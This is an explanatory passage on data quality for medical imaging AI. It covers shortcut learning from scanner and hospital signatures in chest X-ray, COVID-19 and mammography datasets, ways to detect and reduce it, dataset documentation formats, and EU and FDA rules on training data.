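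This table shows only that a shortcut is available. Checking whether a model uses it requires the model's scores. Pedersen's team trained a classifier on the features of MedCLIP, a network pretrained on chest X-rays and reports. For pneumothorax, its AUROC was 0.875 on all test images, but 0.801 within the Philips images and 0.852 within the others. The total can be higher than both because it also compares positives from one maker with negatives from another. The published figures imply that the 78 Philips images with pneumothorax outscored, on average, about 80% of the Philips negatives but at least 94% of the Imaging Dynamics negatives. Since the positives are the same in both comparisons, the classifier gives the Imaging Dynamics negatives lower scores, as a scanner shortcut would. The difference could also arise if the Philips machines X-rayed sicker patients, whose X-rays are harder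 to tell from those showing pneumothorax.

A table with no differences is evidence only about the fields it covers. If a copy of the dataset is missing the hospital and scanner columns, developers can still compare the labels with properties of the image files, such as image size, compression and average brightness.

### Training a model to recognise the source

If the metadata name the source of each image, developers can train a network to predict the source instead of the diagnosis, splitting the data by patient as usual. Using only images labelled negative is best, because otherwise the network could identify a hospital with many pneumonia cases from the signs of pneumonia.

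Rafferty and Rajan used a network to identify which of four datasets a chest X-ray came from. They included only frontal images but did not limit the test to healthy patients. The network's overall sensitivity, which gives larger datasets more weight, was 0.985. Guessing evenly among the four would be right 25% of the time, and always naming the largest would be right for about 35% of the images. The network recognised almost every image from MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, and 89.7% of those from CheXpert. The test does not show whether it used text in the corners, scanner characteristics or the way each hospital processed its images.

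Preparing all images in the same way does not remove these signatures. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) cropped mammograms from three datasets to the breast, blacked out the background, including any markers, and scaled the brightness of each image to the same range. A simple classifier on top of a pretrained network still separated the three datasets almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.9998. One of the datasets consists of scanned film, which probably made it easy to recognise.

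A recognisable image source creates a risk that the model will use it for diagnosis, but doesn't prove that it does. In the same mammography experiments, the researchers started from a Canadian screening programme with 149 suspicious cases among 5,997, then added biopsied abnormal cases from the other two datasets to the training data. All the normal images still came from Canada, so every training image from elsewhere was abnormal. AUROC on the Canadian test images fell from 0.737 to 0.620, which the researchers attributed to source-specific features.

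Another of its results fits that explanation poorly. When the test set also contained abnormal cases from the other datasets, AUROC was only about 0.65. A model that had learned to call every outside image abnormal should have done very well on that test. The added cases may have hurt performance in another way, for example because they showed obvious tumours while the screening cases were subtle. The fall itself is fairly well supported, although a fifth of 149 cases is only about 30, and the analysis treated the four views of each examination as independent.

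### Hiding the anatomy

Developers can also cover the part of the image that should contain the disease and train on the rest. For pneumonia, they would black out both lungs. A rectangle is safer than an exact outline, because the outline's shape can reveal a large heart or a collapsed lung. If the model still predicts pneumonia well, something outside the lungs is predicting the label.

Maguolo and colleagues tested models on early COVID-19 images with the lung region excluded. The models identified which of two datasets an image came from with an AUROC between 0.92 and 1.00, and predicted the COVID-19 label with an AUROC of 0.68.

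Suppose that a model trained on the example collection with the lungs hidden reaches an AUROC of 0.69, the same as predicting the label from the hospital alone. The model has then probably learned to identify the hospital. This would not show that a model trained on complete images does the same, since the lungs may be more informative. A high score can also have a medical explanation, because the posture of a patient too ill to stand changes every part of the image. A low score does not rule out that a model trained on complete images uses the source, because scanner differences in contrast and sharpness also affect the lungs, where a network can detect them.

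### Testing on a hospital left out of training

Developers can train on all sources but one and test on the one left out. With the example collection, they would train on hospital A and test on hospital B, then swap. Rafferty and Rajan did something similar, training on one of four public datasets at a time and testing on all four. The table gives the AUROC of DenseNet161, a common network, averaged over six labels.

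| Trained on | Tested on PadChest | ChestX-ray14 | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PadChest | 0.944 | 0.814 | 0.578 | 0.646 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.723 | 0.921 | 0.652 | 0.516 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.490 | 0.478 | 0.879 | 0.501 |
| CheXpert | 0.766 | 0.550 | 0.561 | 0.848 |

The model trained on PadChest scores 0.944 on PadChest but 0.646 on CheXpert. Shortcuts cannot account for the whole drop, since a model trained on CheXpert itself scores only 0.848 there. That leaves a gap of about 0.20 to explain, rather than 0.30.

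Differing label definitions account for some of the remainder. Rafferty and Rajan had to match labels across the datasets to compare them, so "lung cancer" meant a mass or nodule in ChestX-ray14 and PadChest but a lung lesion in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Disputed labels also lower the scores, and radiologists disputed labels in both American datasets that the study reviewed.

Differences in label definitions cannot explain every drop in performance. The same software labelled MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, yet the AUROC of the model trained on MIMIC-CXR drops from 0.879 to 0.501 on CheXpert, no better than guessing. A drop this large suggests a crude difference in the images as the network receives them, but the study did not isolate the cause. Scores from a single network are also unstable. Among seven networks trained on CheXpert, AUROC on PadChest ranged from 0.543 to 0.880, and the best of them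 scored higher there than on CheXpert (0.816).

With thresholds tuned on PadChest, DenseNet161 had an average specificity of 4.5% on CheXpert, so it classified nearly every healthy image as diseased. Tuning the thresholds on local images can fix this kind of failure, but it cannot improve an AUROC of 0.646, because it does not change how the model ranks images.

To separate the causes in the example collection, developers would need specialists to label images from both hospitals under one definition. They would also need to train a model on each hospital's images to find out how high a score is possible there.

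### The COVID-19 collections

In early 2020 there were few public X-rays of patients with COVID-19, so researchers took diseased and healthy images from wherever they could find them. Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 of the resulting studies in 2021, and none of the models was of potential clinical use, according to the University of Cambridge's *Novel Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2*. Sixteen of the studies used the same comparison X-rays, all of children between one and five years old, while the COVID-19 patients were mostly adults. Roberts said the only useful thing a model trained on these images could do was "tell the difference between children and adults".

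DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical collection to find out what models learned from it. The collection combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative ones from ChestX-ray14, so every systematic difference between the two sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. The models did well on new images from the same collection but lost half of their performance on X-rays from Spain.

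The three researchers checked other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks did no better. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have a normal X-ray. The gap remained when the researchers counted as positive only those images on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

They then tested the shortcuts by changing the images. X-rays carry a letter that marks the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the two sources. Moving the marker from a COVID-19 image to a negative one raised the model's predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, because patients in the two sources were positioned differently. This kind of test gives stronger evidence than hiding the lungs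 because it shows that a trained model responds to a particular feature, but it can only examine features that someone has thought of changing.

DeGrave and colleagues also built a second collection that looked much safer because both classes came from the same Spanish region and the same research team. Models trained on it also failed on data from elsewhere. The negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, in different years, so the two classes still did not share a source.

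A good result at another hospital would not have ruled out shortcuts either, because the same shortcut can work at both hospitals. The networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections. If COVID-19 patients in both places were more often men, or more often had their X-ray taken in bed, a model could use that and still pass the external test.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for less visible differences. They randomly split 46,894 normal X-rays in half and changed the contrast or sharpness of one half, so a network trained to tell the halves apart could learn only that change. They then applied the network to COVID-19 datasets. Its scores should have been unrelated to the diagnosis, so an AUROC far from 0.5 indicates a shortcut. On COVIDx, a public collection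 assembled from several sources, AUROC was 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On three collections that medical professionals assembled, it was between 0.45 and 0.56.

The team also trained one diagnostic model on COVIDx and another on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group that had collected both classes at the same hospitals in the same months. The table gives each model's AUROCs on test images from its own collection and on the three other collections.

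| Trained on | Own test images | Wisconsin | Spain | MIDRC (several US institutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A developer who saw only the first column would have picked the worse model. A perfect score on a task that radiologists find hard is a reason to check whether the model is relying on a shortcut.

The contrast network could also distinguish real X-rays from synthetic healthy ones almost perfectly. Developers who add synthetic pneumonia images to balance the classes may therefore create a shortcut, because every synthetic image is positive.

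### Chest drains, pen marks and other objects

Some shortcuts are objects in the image. Oakden-Rayner saw chest drains on most of the pneumothorax images he checked, and Pedersen and colleagues cite a test by his team in which a network trained on ChestX-ray14 had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. A model can similarly use pacemakers as a sign of chronic heart disease. Pen marks, rulers and dark corners can indicate the diagnosis in skin photographs, and a text marker on an X-ray may show that the patient was in intensive care, where pneumonia is common.

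Metadata seldom record such objects, so someone has to label them. Pedersen's own test found a much smaller gap for drains, 0.840 against 0.812, but the drain labels were doubtful. People had marked drains on the images with pneumothorax, and software had marked them on the images without it. The software marked a drain on 46% of the test images without pneumothorax, which seems far too many, and it missed drains on three of the five images that the researchers inspected. Non-specialists can learn to recognise a drain, so having people mark a few hundred images of both classes is affordable and gives a sounder comparison.

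### Remedies and their limits

The best remedy is to collect diseased and healthy images at the same hospitals, over the same period and with the same machines, as Henry Ford did. Developers who download their data cannot do that, but they can leave out a source that supplies only one class. They can also weight the images so that the source no longer predicts the label. The weight for each combination of hospital and label is

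(share of images from the hospital × share of images with the label) / share of images with both

| | Images | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, pneumonia | 400 | 1.88 | 750 |
| A, negative | 7,100 | 0.95 | 6,750 |
| B, pneumonia | 600 | 0.42 | 250 |
| B, negative | 1,900 | 1.18 | 2,250 |

After weighting, pneumonia makes up 10% of the images at both hospitals. The 400 pneumonia images from hospital A count for three times as much as the 600 from hospital B, so errors in A's labels matter more. Weighting does not remove shortcuts within a hospital, such as a portable machine that staff use only for the sickest patients. It is also impossible to use weighting on the early COVID-19 collections, because no hospital had images of both classes.

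Cropping out markers and keeping only the lungs removes the visible shortcuts. But the mammograms remained recognisable after such treatment, and in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux isolated the lungs before classifying the images and still found signs of dataset bias. Standardising contrast and sharpness might also help, but it risks altering the faint shadows that indicate disease.

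Another approach is adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the source from the first network's features, while the first learns to make this difficult and still predict the diagnosis. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* lists it among the ways to limit the damage, and warns that adding more data does not necessarily help. If the source and the diagnosis coincide completely, as in the COVID-19 collections, hiding one also hides the other. Even in the example collection, hospital B's patients have more pneumonia than hospital A's, at least according to the labels, so a network trained to hide which hospital an image came from may discard some real signs of pneumonia.

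DeGrave and colleagues also suggest choosing a different prediction task, such as scoring how much of the lung shows signs of disease. A radiologist has to look at the lungs to assign this score, so the label depends less on where the image came from. Changing the task does not remove the shortcut if one hospital's patients are sicker, because their scores will be higher.

In the example collection, weighting would deal with the difference between the hospitals. But the developers already have a reason to leave out hospital B's images, and doing so removes this shortcut completely. They would then have to repeat the comparison by scanner, view and year within hospital A, and find another hospital for the external test.

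## Recording the checks and meeting the rules

In a quality record, developers write down what they checked in a dataset, what they found and what they decided. Without one, a colleague who inherits the training data cannot tell why some images are missing or whether anyone traced where the labels came from. Companies that sell diagnostic software also need these records for regulators.

### What the record holds

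The record begins with where and when the developers downloaded the data, the version, the number of images and patients, and a checksum. To get one checksum for a whole dataset, developers compute a checksum for every file, including the label spreadsheet, list these checksums in order of file name, and compute the checksum of that list. Changing a single label then changes the final checksum. If the developers correct 120 labels in the example collection, they have a new version and should not compare its test scores with scores from the old one.

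Each check gets an entry with the method, the date, the person responsible, the result with its uncertainty, and the action that followed. If nobody ran a check, the entry should read "not done", because an empty cell is ambiguous, like a blank label in CheXpert. Excluded images go in a separate list with the reason and the reviewer. Each image gets one line, which prevents double counting when, for example, a knee X-ray from hospital B has two reasons for exclusion.

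For the example collection, the entries could read as follows:

| Check | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Hospital A traced to its original release, no source found for hospital B | Leave B out of any model for patients |
| Comparison with the original | Copy lacks 300 of A's X-rays, all marked uncertain | Restore them and have radiologists label them |
| Expert audit of 400 labels | PPV 65% (58% to 71%), sensitivity 78% (59% to 90%) | Have specialists relabel the test set |
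| Search for wrong labels | 120 of 190 suspects wrong, about 410 errors left | Correct the 120 |
| Missing data | Age missing from 1,500 images, all from B; side view missing more often with pneumonia | Train on frontal images, without age |
| Patient overlap | 84% of test images would share a patient with the training set after a split by image | Split by patient |
| Unusual images | 150 flagged: 73 faulty, 14 with impossible metadata, 63 sound | Replace or exclude the 73, blank the 14 values, keep the 63 |
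| Class balance | Pneumonia label on 5.3% of A's images and 24% of B's | Calculate PPV for the clinic's own prevalence |
| Shortcuts | Hospital alone predicts the label with an AUROC of 0.69 | Leave out B, then test scanner, view and year within A |

The record ends with a decision, for each intended use, to accept the data, accept them for limited use, or reject them.

| Use | Decision |
|---|---|
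| Learning to write training code | Accept |
| Research on pneumonia detection | Accept hospital A's images for limited use, once specialists have relabelled the test set |
| A model for patients | Reject the collection as it stands; hospital A's images could be part of the training data if the test data come from another hospital |

Leaving out hospital B also makes some entries out of date. Only about 80 of the 200 audited pneumonia labels came from hospital A. Even if the PPV there were also 65%, its interval would widen to 54–75%. The developers should therefore repeat the audit on the images they intend to keep.

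### Formats for documenting data

Several groups have published formats for this kind of information, and they suit different people.

| Format | Who fills it in | What it captures | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets for Datasets | Dataset makers | Purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses and upkeep | Written answers to set questions |
| TRIPOD+AI | Researchers who report a prediction model | Source of the data, along with the model's design and results | Checklist for a paper |
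| STANDING Together | Dataset makers and users | Which patients the data include or leave out, and the resulting risk of bias | Recommendations |
| VIDS | Dataset makers | Who annotated each image, when and with what tool | Files that a program can check |
| MAP | Anyone who combines datasets | Source datasets, overlaps, removal of duplicates and licences | A short file that a program can read |

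None of these replaces the developers' own record, because none was designed to document a decision about whether a particular copy of a dataset is good enough for a particular use.

A datasheet can hold details that fit no standard field. In their datasheet for CheXpert, Garbin and colleagues explain that the test labels are the majority vote of five radiologists, who worked from the images. They also report that 315 of the 64,540 training patients have more than 30 images each, and that this 0.5% of patients supplies 6.1% of the images. But no program can check whether a free-text answer is complete or true.

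*VIDS* gives each annotation a small file with fields for the annotator, tool, date and reviewer, and provides a free program that tests the dataset against 21 rules. The requirements are deliberately low, so an annotation can pass with only the annotator's code number and the name of the tool. The rule on training and test splits checks only that a file describing them exists, so a split that put one patient in both sets could pass.

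Joan Muthu and John Shalen, who wrote the standard, demonstrated it by converting 100 CT scans from LIDC-IDRI. The converted dataset passed all 21 rules, but for 27 of the 89 patients with usable annotations, the radiologists' outlines overlapped so little that Muthu and Shalen rated the agreement as poor. They accept that a dataset in their format can still be bad, but write that the format makes its problems visible.

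An audit of four well-known datasets covered 22 items, five of them about provenance. Each item scored 1 if a program could read it in the dataset's files, 0.5 if it existed in some other form, and 0 if it was absent. The Medical Segmentation Decathlon (MSD) is a collection of scans for ten outlining tasks.

| Category | Maximum | LIDC-IDRI | BraTS | CheXpert | MSD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
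| Structure | 6 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Imaging | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Annotation | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 41% |
| Provenance | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| Quality | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Training and test splits | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 38% |
| Total | 22 | 6 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 29% |

The totals are low partly because Muthu and Shalen scored older datasets against their own standard. One of the 22 points is for a marker file that only VIDS datasets have, and another is for outlines of the findings, which CheXpert was never meant to include. CheXpert's zero for provenance also looks too harsh. Its paper and datasheet describe the qualifications of the radiologists who labelled the validation and test images, which should have earned half a point under the scoring rules. The 8% refers to records of individual annotations and does not mean that the data's origin is unknown.

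MAP instead addresses the overlaps that spread as researchers merge public datasets. For each source, Kirchhoff and colleagues ask whether the collection uses all or part of it, what it derives from, how the images were changed, and what licence applies. In the example collection, MAP would show hospital A's images as a partial copy (7,500 of 7,800) and the derivation of hospital B's images as unknown. A later user could then see both problems without repeating the search. The fields also fit into a VIDS dataset, so dataset makers can use both.

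### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Diagnostic software normally counts as one, because it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess before sale. Article 10 sets the duties on data, and they fall on the company that makes the system, wherever its data came from. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Most of its duties correspond to a check in the quality record:

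| Article 10 covers | Matching entry in the record |
|---|---|
| The origin of the data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection | Provenance |
| Labelling, cleaning and other preparation | Label audit and list of exclusions |
| Assumptions about what the data measure | Written definition of the label |
| Whether there are enough suitable data | Counts by class, patient and hospital |
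| Possible biases, and measures against them | Results by patient group, and shortcuts |
| Gaps and shortcomings | Missing labels, records and images |

The data must also suit the system's purpose, represent its future patients well enough, and be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The non-binding summary on the same page omits "to the best extent possible", which makes the duty look impossible to meet. Article 10 sets no maximum error rate, so a company with 5% of its labels wrong, as in the example collection, would have to argue that it had done what it reasonably could. The data must also reflect the place where the system will operate, which is a reason to test at a hospital like the intended one.

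These rules do not yet bind makers of diagnostic software. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published on 24 July 2026 and now in force, postponed the high-risk rules for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Software already on the market by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, which may matter for software sold to public hospitals.

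The duties could still shrink before they apply. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify which duties it will limit where product law already gives equal protection, and those in Article 10 may be among them. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed a larger change in a separate revision of medical device law. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, the revision would exempt medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements but let the Commission write specific AI rules for them later. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records that several governments support a single set of rules for these devices. Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

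For now, the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies, and Kirchhoff's team notes that it stresses documentation of the data used to verify and validate a system. Notified bodies, which assess medical devices, would also check compliance with Article 10 of the AI Act in the same assessment. Team-NB, their European association, warns that they may need a completely new designation under the Act to do so. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply.

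### What American regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may market diagnostic software. Its most detailed advice on data is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a January 2025 draft that recommends companies describe how they collected, cleaned and annotated their data, what reference standard they used, how they kept test data separate from training data, and whether the data represent the intended patients. The draft includes an example of a model card, a short public summary of what a model does and how well it works.

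The document is marked "Draft – Not for Implementation", and even a final version would contain recommendations rather than binding rules. Companies still have good reason to follow them, because FDA staff will ask similar questions when they review a product. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026.

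The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a company describe planned changes to its software in advance, such as retraining on new images, and then make them without a new application each time. The plan has to cover how the company will manage the new data, so it would make sense to include a quality record for each new batch. For devices that generate text or images, the FDA (2026) has so far issued only a discussion paper, in August, and asked for comments.

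### What the rules leave out

The AI Act does not cover systems developed and used only for scientific research (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). *Recital 25* on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that this exemption protects scientific freedom, and that product development is also outside the Act until a system reaches the market or enters service. A team can therefore train a model on a table of unknown origin, publish it and recommend it to doctors without any duty under Article 10. Many studies built on the stroke and diabetes tables did much the same.

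The research exemption ends when a hospital uses the model to care for patients. The American position is less settled. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, for a separate law on models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. Gottlieb thinks such models should be regulated, but not in the same way as commercial devices.

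It is harder to tell whether the AI Act covers free online tools. The Act can apply to a free tool, because its definition of supplying a product includes giving it away in the course of a commercial activity. A calculator that a student or university group puts online without any commercial activity may fall outside that definition. Even where the law applies, regulators can enforce it only if they know the tool exists, and its makers may not think of it as a medical device.

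Article 10 also places no duties on the people who upload datasets or on the platforms that host them. A company that uses a Kaggle copy of a dataset has to document where the data came from, but the uploader doesn't have to help.

### Should provenance statements be compulsory?

Journals and platforms could fill part of this gap, since nearly all the research passes through them. Gibson and colleagues recommend that both require provenance reporting. Dominy describes a stricter scheme, based on a framework by the data researcher Felix Ritchie, in which journals would publish only papers that use validated data sets. Medical experts would collect the data, an outside service would certify them, and an accredited registry would store them. A paper would need ethical approval and a data security certificate before a journal's integrity team verified it.

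The objection that checks take too much work applies more to certificates than to statements. If an inspector needed two working days per dataset, certifying the 1,034 public datasets that Kirchhoff's team gathered would take one person about nine years. The makers of a dataset could state who collected the images, where and when, and how they were labelled, in an hour or two. Good old datasets whose makers have retired might never get a certificate. The scheme would store data with blockchain technology, which can reveal later tampering but cannot show that the original labels were right. Elizabeth Green, who studies data integrity, also doubts that locking data away is the solution, and points to DermAtlas, an open collection of skin images that helps doctors diagnose very rare conditions.

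The statement can give a hospital's name and a range of years without identifying anyone in a collection of 65,000 patients. Those details might identify patients with a rare disease at a small hospital, so there the statement could protect their privacy by giving a region instead of the hospital's name. Annotators can also stay anonymous, as the radiologists of LIDC-IDRI did.

The most serious objection to statements is that people can fill in a form without thinking, or lie. The CheXpert datasheet describes every image as complete although most of the labels are blank, and papers that used the stroke table gave several conflicting origins for it. A compulsory form might lead people to invent more origins. Still, a reviewer can check a named hospital, and a false answer gives a journal clear grounds for retraction.

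A rule would be more useful if it accepted "unknown" as an answer, because otherwise honest authors will be tempted to guess. The answer also has to have consequences. One paper admitted that its data had no known origin but still recommended its model to clinicians. A journal could publish work on data of unknown origin as a comparison of methods but refuse any recommendation to use the model on patients.

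Compulsory statements seem worth the small effort they take, while certificates make more sense for data used in products than for all research data. There is only indirect evidence that statements would work. PhysioNet's metadata checks show that a repository can enforce such a rule, but PhysioNet is far smaller than Kaggle. A platform of Kaggle's size could require the statement for medical datasets, display "origin unknown" beside the download button, and leave detailed checks to the journals and companies that rely on the data.
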